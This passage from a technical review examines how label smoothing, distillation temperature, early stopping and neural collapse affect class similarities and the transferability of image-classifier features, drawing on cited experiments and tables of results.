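For a ResNet-50, smoothing lowered the variance from 0.322 to 0.311. In a longer training run, smoothing lowered it by 0.013, while CutMix, a common augmentation method that pastes part of one image into another, lowered it by 0.022. If a lower variance means lost similarities, CutMix erases more of them than smoothing does. But the variance is a rough measure of similarity to the wrong classes, because it also depends on how much the probability of the correct class differs between images.

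Their distillation results were the opposite of Müller's. They trained students only on the teacher's predictions, at a temperature of 1, and averaged three runs. On ImageNet, a ResNet-18 student reached 71.8% accuracy with a ResNet-50 teacher trained with label smoothing and 71.4% with one trained on hard labels. For a ResNet-50 student, the figures were 77.1% and 76.3%. The two teachers were almost equally accurate, so the gains weren't simply due to a more accurate teacher. The gains were larger on CUB-200-2011, a dataset of 200 bird species, but there the smoothed teacher was 1.6 points more accurate.

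### Distillation temperature

Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022) argue in *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* that the two groups disagreed because they had used different temperatures. The MNIST students had learned to match the teacher's logits directly, which is equivalent to using a high temperature. Chandrasegaran and colleagues repeated the ImageNet and bird experiments at four temperatures, again with ResNet-50 teachers.

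| Student and dataset | Teacher's labels | $T=1$ | $T=2$ | $T=3$ | $T=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | Hard | 71.5% | 71.3% | 69.6% | 66.2% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | Smoothed | 71.6% | 68.4% | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Hard | 76.5% | 76.2% | 75.4% | 74.3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Smoothed | 77.0% | 76.1% | 75.8% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-18, birds | Hard | 80.2% | 80.8% | 80.8% | 73.6% |
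| ResNet-18, birds | Smoothed | 80.9% | 80.4% | 78.2% | 67.2% |
| ResNet-50, birds | Hard | 82.9% | 82.5% | 82.1% | 79.8% |
| ResNet-50, birds | Smoothed | 83.7% | 83.4% | 82.1% | 77.2% |

At a temperature of 1, the smoothed teacher produced the better student in all four cases. At higher temperatures it lost this advantage, except with the ResNet-50 student on ImageNet. The ResNet-18 students were affected most.

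Chandrasegaran and colleagues attribute this to the similarities between classes that remain after smoothing. Averaged over 1,300 pictures of standard poodles, a smoothed teacher's predictions still gave the other two kinds of poodle higher probabilities than unrelated classes. A higher temperature increases these probabilities relative to the correct one, which pulls the student's clusters for similar classes back together and undoes the separation that smoothing created. The researchers measured this shift for ten classes of dogs and snakes. But when they raised the temperature from 1 to 3, the ResNet-18 student's relative distances to similar classes shrank by less than 3% on the training images, which seems small next to a five-point fall in accuracy.

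The number of classes may also matter. A teacher that exactly matches smoothed targets with $\alpha = 0.1$ on ImageNet gives the correct class a probability of 0.90. This falls to 0.087 at a temperature of 2 and 0.020 at 3. The rest is spread evenly over 999 wrong classes, so the student is trained mostly to match logits that carry no information.

Temperature doesn't explain everything. In Müller's CIFAR-10 experiment, the smoothed teachers used a temperature of 1 and still did worse than hard-label teachers whose temperature had been varied. In the table, when each teacher uses its best temperature, which is a fairer comparison, the ResNet-18 students do almost equally well with either teacher, and the ResNet-50 students do 0.5–0.8 points better with the smoothed one. A smoothed teacher can evidently teach well, but raising its temperature doesn't restore the differences between images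 that smoothing removed.

### Teachers from earlier in training

If the similarities between classes fade as a network fits its labels, a teacher from earlier in training might produce better students, even if it is less accurate. Cho and Hariharan (2019) found this in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*. They trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 for different numbers of epochs and distilled each into a much narrower network of the same depth. The table gives the test errors, with the students' errors averaged over five runs.

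| Teacher's epochs | Teacher, 16 layers | Student, 16 layers | Teacher, 28 layers | Student, 28 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | | 8.75% | | 7.10% |
| 35 | 6.24% | 7.78% | 6.02% | 6.80% |
| 50 | 5.50% | 7.60% | 5.09% | 6.75% |
| 65 | 5.27% | 7.48% | 4.66% | 6.82% |
| 80 | 4.98% | 7.64% | 4.58% | 6.82% |
| 200 | 4.41% | 8.03% | 4.06% | 7.23% |

The teachers trained for 200 epochs were the most accurate but produced the worst students. In the 28-layer case, the student did slightly worse than one trained without a teacher. Each early-stopped teacher had completed its own shortened learning-rate schedule, rather than being a checkpoint from the 200-epoch run.

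Cho and Hariharan attribute the result to the student's limited size. A small network may be unable to imitate the complicated function that a large one has learned, and students disagreed with their teachers on more test images when the teachers were larger. They rejected the possibility that a well-trained teacher's predictions are too close to hard labels, because raising the temperature to 20 on ImageNet didn't stop larger teachers from producing worse students. That test shows that the softmax function wasn't just hiding the similarities, but they may still have been missing from the logits, in which case no temperature could restore them.

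In *Distillation ≈ Early Stopping?*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) focus on these similarities. They trained a 28-layer wide residual network on CIFAR-100 for between 40 and 200 epochs and distilled it into a five-layer network. The best student came from the teacher trained for 80 epochs, although the teacher showed no overfitting with longer training. Their theory covers very wide networks trained on squared error, which fit the strong directions in the data first, much as in least squares. Such a network eventually reproduces its hard labels exactly, and its predictions then contain no information beyond the labels. They conclude that a large teacher can teach a student more than the labels do only if its training stops early. This conclusion is too strong for cross-entropy, because training never reaches the labels exactly and fully trained teachers often improve their students.

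In *Efficient Knowledge Distillation from Model Checkpoints*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022) used checkpoints from a single 200-epoch run on CIFAR-100 as teachers. The table gives the students' test accuracy, averaged over five runs.

| Teacher and student | No teacher | Epoch 60 | Epoch 100 | Epoch 140 | Epoch 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet to narrower WideResNet | 70.4% | 72.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 72.7% |
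| WideResNet to MobileNetV2 | 64.5% | 68.2% | 69.0% | 68.5% | 68.0% |
| ResNet-110 to ResNet-32 | 70.2% | 70.7% | 72.5% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| ResNet-110 to MobileNetV2 | 64.5% | 67.8% | 68.8% | 69.0% | 68.6% |

The WideResNet teacher's accuracy was 63.0% at epoch 100 and 76.5% at the end of training, yet students trained with the earlier checkpoint did as well or better. The gain over the final checkpoint was at most one point, with none for ResNet-32. The students also trained on the hard labels, which probably made up for many of the teacher's mistakes.

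Wang and colleagues then compared the classes directly, much as Aghajanyan had done. They averaged the WideResNet's logits over the test images of each class and calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of averages. The similarities varied more at epoch 100 than at epoch 200, as did those calculated from the predicted probabilities at a temperature of 5. This is better evidence than Aghajanyan's matrices because it comes from test images and includes the logits. But the earlier checkpoint misclassified many more images, and its mistakes would themselves make the averages of similar classes overlap.

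### The information-bottleneck account

Kudo (2025), in *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck*, gives a theoretical reason why discarding information about individual images might be desirable. The information bottleneck is a principle for choosing a representation $Z$ of an input $X$. The representation should reveal as much as possible about the label $Y$ while revealing only a limited amount about the input:

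$$\text{maximise } I(Z;Y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(X;Z) \le r$$

Here $I$ is mutual information and $r$ is the limit. Kudo takes $Z$ to be a class drawn at random from the network's predicted probabilities. $I(Z;Y)$ cannot exceed $I(X;Z)$, because the network's only input is the image. If the two are equal, the prediction carries no information about the image beyond its label.

Kudo proved that label smoothing achieves this equality on the training set if no image appears with two different labels and the network is flexible enough to match every target. With $K$ equally common classes, both quantities are then $\log K$ minus the entropy of the smoothed target. For CIFAR-10 and $\alpha = 0.1$, this is $2.30 - 0.50 = 1.80$. Changing $\alpha$ moves the network along the line of best possible trade-offs. Kudo found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on a dataset of flower photographs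 lay on this line.

A network that matched its hard labels exactly would also lie on it, with both quantities at 2.30. So in theory, fitting either kind of label perfectly erases the similarities. In practice, training on hard labels preserves more of them, because once the correct logit is much larger than the others, the gradients on the wrong logits are tiny and do little to make those logits equal.

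The result depends on each image having only one label. Kudo also examined CIFAR-10H, in which many people labelled each image and sometimes disagreed. Label smoothing was no longer the best possible trade-off there, probably because it ignores which classes people confuse. An ambiguous animal's resemblance to a dog, for example, is information about its label.

Kudo's other experiments were on the penultimate layer. In one, the network had to classify CIFAR-10 pictures that were partly covered by MNIST digits. Kudo then trained a separate classifier to read the digit from the penultimate activations. This classifier did significantly worse when the network had been trained with label smoothing, so smoothing had removed irrelevant details as well as similarities. Accuracy on the CIFAR-10 pictures did not improve significantly. The theory doesn't predict the loss of digit information, because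 it covers only the network's output. Kudo points out that a network could in principle compress its output while keeping redundant information in its internal layers.

### Can lost similarities measure overfitting?

The loss of similarities between classes is a poor measure of overfitting as judged by accuracy. Label smoothing removes differences between images of the same class without making the network less accurate. In Wang's WideResNet, class similarities varied less at epoch 200 than at epoch 100, but accuracy rose by more than 13 points. Using lost similarities as a signal to stop training would have ended that run far too early.

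The case is somewhat better for test loss, since lost similarities could partly explain why label smoothing did worse than hard labels after temperature scaling in Horowitz and Gal's comparison. But test loss can also rise just because the logits grow, even when the class similarities stay intact.

A direct test of Aghajanyan's hypothesis would track the similarities on unseen images over several training runs, after temperature scaling, and compare them with the classes people confuse. If the similarities moved away from the human pattern just as the scaled test loss began to rise, that would be good evidence for it. The covariance matrices can't provide this evidence because they come from training images at only two points in time.

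## Which regularised features remain useful for other tasks?

Differences between images of the same class help a network little in predicting its training labels, but they can matter a great deal when someone reuses the network for another task. To find out what information a network retains, researchers freeze its weights, run images from a new dataset through it, and train a simple classifier on the penultimate layer's activations, called features. They compare the result with that of fine-tuning, which can also change the features.

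Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained eight ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with each of nine objectives. ImageNet accuracy was 77.0% with plain cross-entropy, 77.6% with label smoothing and 77.5% with dropout on the penultimate layer. They then tested the networks on eight other datasets.

| New dataset | Frozen, plain | Frozen, label smoothing | Frozen, dropout | Fine-tuned, plain | Fine-tuned, label smoothing | Fine-tuned, dropout |
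|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 76.9% | 75.2% | 75.0% | 84.1% | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| Birdsnap (bird species) | 55.4% | 53.6% | 53.6% | 76.2% | 76.3% | 76.5% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 62.0% | 61.6% | 61.2% | 63.4% | 63.6% | 63.9% |
| Stanford Cars (car models) | 60.3% | 54.8% | 54.7% | 91.3% | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets (cat and dog breeds) | 92.0% | 92.9% | 92.6% | 93.1% | 93.7% | 93.9% |

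With frozen features, label smoothing and dropout each lowered accuracy by more than five points on Stanford Cars compared with plain cross-entropy, and by less on most other datasets. They helped only on Pets. After fine-tuning, the differences almost vanished. Average accuracy over all eight datasets was 86.2% for plain cross-entropy, 86.3% for label smoothing and 86.4% for dropout. Three of the other objectives did up to 1.1 points worse than plain cross-entropy after fine-tuning, largely because of lower accuracy on SUN397.

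The results for frozen features held for a second architecture, Inception v3, and for chest X-rays, a very different kind of image. On 22,431 X-rays, features from plain cross-entropy were best or tied for best at detecting each of five conditions. But with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image according to the training images most similar to it, label smoothing was also slightly ahead on Birdsnap and SUN397.

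### Class separation

Kornblith and colleagues attribute the loss to class separation, which is higher when the features of each class form a tighter cluster relative to the overall spread. They measure the distance between two images as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their features. If $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ is the average distance between images of the same class and $\bar d_{\text{total}}$ is the average over all pairs of classes, including each class with itself, then

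$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}}.$$

In an example with two cat images and two ship images, the distance is 0.5 between the cats, 0.5 between the ships, and 1 between any cat and any ship. The averages also count each image paired with itself, at distance 0, so $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ is 0.25 and $\bar d_{\text{total}}$ is 0.625. This gives a class separation of 0.6. If both 0.5 distances shrink to 0.1, class separation rises to 0.90. The network can still tell cats from ships, but a new classifier that has to tell one cat from the other has a much smaller difference to use.

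The table orders the nine objectives by class separation. Sigmoid cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Logit normalisation fixes the overall size of the logits, the logit penalty discourages large logits, and cosine softmax computes logits from the angle between an image's features and each class's weights.

| Objective | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Food-101 accuracy, frozen |
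|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.349 | 74.6% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.420 | 72.7% |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9% | 0.427 | 73.4% |
| Dropout | 77.5% | 0.461 | 72.6% |
| Logit normalisation | 77.8% | 0.517 | 66.3% |
| Extra weight decay on final layer | 77.7% | 0.572 | 70.6% |
| Logit penalty | 77.7% | 0.601 | 68.1% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 62.0% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 39.8% |

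Across the nine objectives, class separation had a rank correlation of −0.93 with average accuracy on frozen features. But the objectives differ in many other ways, so Kornblith and colleagues also varied class separation within a single objective, cosine softmax, which divides the cosines by a temperature during training. At a low temperature, the logits can be far apart even when an image's features match its class's weights only loosely, so tightening the clusters reduces the loss less.

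| Training temperature | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Stanford Cars, frozen | Oxford Flowers, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.9% | 0.236 | 62.9% | 93.6% |
| 0.02 | 77.0% | 0.358 | 58.5% | 91.2% |
| 0.04 | 77.6% | 0.562 | 45.1% | 82.2% |
| 0.08 | 77.6% | 0.770 | 25.7% | 63.2% |

Raising the temperature from 0.04 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy unchanged but lowered accuracy on Stanford Cars by 19 points. This is stronger evidence that class separation itself makes frozen features less useful for other tasks, and it shows that some of the separation does not improve ImageNet accuracy.

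Greater class separation doesn't require a closer fit to the training labels. Training accuracy was 93.6% with both plain cross-entropy and label smoothing, 92.3% with dropout and 91.7% with squared error, which had by far the highest class separation. Kornblith and colleagues describe features with high class separation as overfitted to the training classes rather than to the training images. When they trained a new classifier on 40,000 ImageNet validation images, features from plain cross-entropy gave the worst results, so greater class separation helps when the classes stay the same.

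Class overlap may explain the exception on Pets, since 25 of its 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes. Simply mapping an ImageNet classifier's predictions to each dataset's classes gave 71.2% accuracy on Pets, but only 4.0% on Stanford Cars, which shares no classes with ImageNet. Shared classes don't always favour regularised features. Nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes match ImageNet classes or groups of them, yet plain cross-entropy still gave the best frozen features there. CIFAR-10's tiny images look very different from ImageNet's, and its single "dog" class covers 90 ImageNet breeds.

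### Why fine-tuning removes the difference

Fine-tuning can repair the features because the objectives mainly affect the layers near the output. Kornblith and colleagues compared layers using centred kernel alignment, which measures whether two layers treat the same pairs of images as similar. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the two layers' activations for the same $n$ images, and $\text{cov}$ is the $n \times n$ matrix of covariances between images, the measure is

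$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\text{vec}(\text{cov}(X)) \cdot \text{vec}(\text{cov}(Y))}{\lVert\text{cov}(X)\rVert_F\,\lVert\text{cov}(Y)\rVert_F},$$

where $\text{vec}$ writes a matrix as one long list. The value is 1 when the two sets of covariances are proportional.

Most layers were very similar across training objectives, and consistent differences appeared only in about the last third of the network. In the penultimate layer, 92.8% of activations were nonzero with plain cross-entropy, but fewer than 25% were with logit normalisation, cosine softmax or squared error. Fine-tuning changes the late layers most, so it largely overwrites the original objective's effects on them.

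Adding dropout to label smoothing gave no higher ImageNet accuracy than label smoothing alone, which also suggests that these objectives work in similar ways. AutoAugment, a data augmentation method, raised accuracy from 77.0% to 77.7% with plain cross-entropy but hardly changed class separation (0.349 and 0.353). Augmentation might therefore improve accuracy without harming frozen features, although this comparison measured only class separation, not performance on other tasks.

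### Does stopping earlier preserve useful features?

The networks with label smoothing or dropout trained for 172 to 180 epochs, compared with 146 for plain cross-entropy, so the longer training might have made their features less useful for other tasks. To check, Kornblith and colleagues tested frozen features every six epochs in one run per objective. Plain cross-entropy was ahead throughout training on most datasets, so stopping the regularised networks earlier would not have closed the gap. Class separation on the training images peaked at epoch 32 with plain cross-entropy and then fell, but was highest at the end of training with every other objective.

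*Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) reports similar results for Inception v4. In networks with more regularisers, earlier checkpoints usually gave better frozen features than the checkpoint with the best ImageNet accuracy, so early stopping reduced the harm from regularisation. It did not remove the harm, because on most datasets the best checkpoint trained without the added regularisers still beat every regularised one.

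Stopping early can help much more when the new task is very different from the original one. In *Towards Inadequately Pre-trained Models in Transfer Learning*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2022) trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and reused its checkpoints to classify MNIST digits. They also split the frozen features using singular value decomposition, which orders their directions by strength. The "strong" directions in the table account for 80% of the sum of the singular values.

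| Checkpoint | CIFAR-10 accuracy | MNIST, frozen | MNIST, strong directions only | MNIST, weak directions only | MNIST, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 5 | 70.24% | 96.47% | 88.24% | 55.45% | 99.30% |
| Epoch 200 | 95.32% | 88.47% | 58.74% | 71.28% | 99.46% |

The early checkpoint was much worse at CIFAR-10, but its frozen features were far better for digits. By epoch 200, the strong directions had become less useful for digits and the weak ones more useful. Apparently, training had adapted the strong directions to the CIFAR-10 classes, while some information about digits remained in weaker directions. After fine-tuning, the later checkpoint did slightly better.

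Deng and colleagues saw a similar pattern in two networks trained on ImageNet. Frozen features were usually best partway through training, while fine-tuning generally worked better from later checkpoints. The 2018 experiments with Inception v4 give less support to early stopping. On most datasets, though clearly not on aircraft, frozen features were best at about the epoch when ImageNet accuracy peaked. The training schedules may partly explain the disagreement, since checkpoints from one run also differ in learning rate.

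*Factors of Transferability for a Generic ConvNet Representation* (2014) found that early stopping didn't improve transfer unless the network was overfitting its original task. However, in *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Deep Representations* (2019), a ResNet-50 trained on food photographs became less useful for classifying birds while its test accuracy on food was still rising. Features can therefore become too specialised before the network shows signs of overfitting its original task.

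There is less reason to stop pretraining early if the network will be fine-tuned. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020), the benefit of pretraining generally grew with later checkpoints and then levelled off. It levelled off at checkpoint 10 on simple drawings, but final accuracy on photographs and clip art kept improving until checkpoint 60.

### Neural collapse

If training continues long after a network has fitted its labels, the variation within each class can almost disappear. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) called this neural collapse in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* and described four changes that occur together.

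- The features of all training images in a class converge to their average, the class mean.
- The class means become equally far from their common centre and as widely separated as possible.
- The final layer's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
- The network in effect assigns each image to the class with the nearest mean.

When the means of $C$ classes are equally spaced and as far apart as possible, the cosine between any two of them, measured from their common centre, is $-1/(C-1)$. With three classes this is −0.5, so the means form an equilateral triangle, the same shape that Müller and colleagues found with label smoothing. In complete collapse, the features of a cat are no more similar to those of a dog than to those of a ship, so neither the class means nor the features of individual training images contain any information about class similarities.

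Papyan and colleagues tracked the process in three network designs on seven datasets, without data augmentation. They measured the spread within classes relative to the spread between them as

$$\frac{1}{C}\,\text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right),$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of features around their class means, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means, and $\dagger$ marks a generalised inverse. The value fell towards zero and kept falling after training error had practically vanished.

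Neural collapse is not the same as overfitting as judged by accuracy. Between the epoch at which training error vanished and the last epoch, test accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 combinations of network and dataset. It fell for one network on CIFAR-100 and two on ImageNet, by up to 2.7 percentage points. The median change across all 21 was a gain of 0.35 points. The count is somewhat biased towards late improvement, because Papyan and colleagues chose each network's learning rate by its test error at the last epoch. It also doesn't reflect test loss, which can rise during this phase as the logits grow.

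Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that features of test images don't collapse the way features of training images do. With more CIFAR-10 training images, the training features collapsed less at the end of training and the test features were more tightly clustered. They conclude that neural collapse mainly reflects how networks fit their training data.

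Complete collapse on test images would severely harm transfer. Suppose a network trained on CIFAR-10 learns only to separate animals from objects, and maps every image in each group to a single point. A classifier using those frozen features could get only one class in each group right, so its accuracy on the original ten classes could not exceed 20%.

Hui and colleagues tested a milder version by training a ResNet on four kinds of animal and four kinds of object, labelled only "animal" or "object". They then fine-tuned its checkpoints to recognise all eight classes. Checkpoints with more collapse were less accurate after fine-tuning, even though every weight could change. Accuracies were nearly equal after fine-tuning from ImageNet. The results probably differ because training on two broad labels did not require the network to keep the distinctions that the new task needed.

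Label smoothing strengthens neural collapse. Guo, Ross and colleagues (*Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, 2024) trained ResNets for 800 epochs with and without it. With smoothing, the features collapsed faster and further, and test error was lower. At the same spread within classes, the class means were also closer to equal separation, because smoothing trains the network to give all wrong classes the same logit. They suggest that equal separation improves accuracy but too much collapse within classes harms it. Smoothing increased both, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

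Frozen features can become much less useful for other tasks long before neural collapse is complete. In Kornblith and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, the networks trained with label smoothing and dropout transferred badly, but their relative spread within classes was still 9.0 and 9.7 respectively, compared with 21.2 for plain cross-entropy.

### Can a network avoid the trade-off?

Some recent methods try to keep tight clusters for the original task and more varied features for new ones. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, did this by using different layers for different purposes. They added two fixed layers before the final classifier to encourage collapse there. For the layers before these, called the encoder, they added a penalty that pushes each image's features $z_n$ away from the nearest other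 image in a batch of $N$:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^N \log\Bigl(\min_{i \ne n}\lVert z_n - z_i\rVert\Bigr)$$

In a VGG network trained on 100 ImageNet classes, the average error on eight new datasets was 41.9% with the encoder's features and 66.4% with those of the added layers. But the added layers were better at detecting images from unfamiliar classes. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the added layers wrongly accepted 65.1% of unfamiliar ones, and the encoder accepted 87.6%. Lee and Cheon found that label smoothing made this kind of detection worse, so tighter clusters of features don't guarantee better detection.

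Harun and colleagues' full method lowered the average transfer error of a VGG network from 49.5% to 41.9% and raised the error on the original classes by only 0.4 points. The gain in transfer depended on replacing batch normalisation in the encoder with group normalisation, which normalises each image independently of the others in its batch. When they kept batch normalisation, the transfer error was 52.0%, worse than the ordinary network's. For a small Vision Transformer, the method hardly changed the transfer error.

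Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, changed label smoothing itself. With smoothing strength $\alpha$, label smoothing is equivalent to adding a penalty to the ordinary cross-entropy:

$$\alpha\Bigl(s_y - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k s_k\Bigr)$$

Here $s_y$ is the logit of the correct class. If a network mistakes a cat for a dog, this penalty pushes the cat logit down, even though the dog logit is too high. MaxSup replaces $s_y$ with the highest logit, so the penalty pushes the dog logit down instead. The two methods are identical for correctly classified images.

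| Objective, ResNet-50 | ImageNet accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy, frozen | Distance within classes, validation images | Class separation, validation images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 76.4% | 81.4% | 0.331 | 0.445 |
| Label smoothing | 76.9% | 74.6% | 0.254 | 0.461 |
| MaxSup | 77.7% | 81.0% | 0.300 | 0.497 |
| Logit penalty | 76.7% | 72.4% | 0.314 | 0.602 |

MaxSup had the highest ImageNet accuracy and kept nearly all the transfer accuracy of plain cross-entropy. It also separated classes more than label smoothing did, so greater separation doesn't always mean worse transfer. Average distance within classes doesn't explain the results either, because the logit penalty had a larger distance than MaxSup but the worst transfer accuracy.

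Evidence that MaxSup features transfer better is still limited. Label smoothing lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by almost seven points here but by less than one in Kornblith and colleagues' experiments, where frozen features also gave much higher accuracy overall. The size of MaxSup's advantage may therefore depend on how researchers train the simple classifier. After fine-tuning for image segmentation, which labels every pixel, MaxSup scored 42.8%, against 42.4% for label smoothing and 42.1% for plain cross-entropy.

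Average class separation may also be too crude a measure to predict transfer. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) studies networks that learn from unlabelled images and then classify new images from a few examples. It links success to low variation within classes along the directions that separate the new classes, even if variation in other directions is large. Two networks with the same average class separation could therefore transfer very differently.
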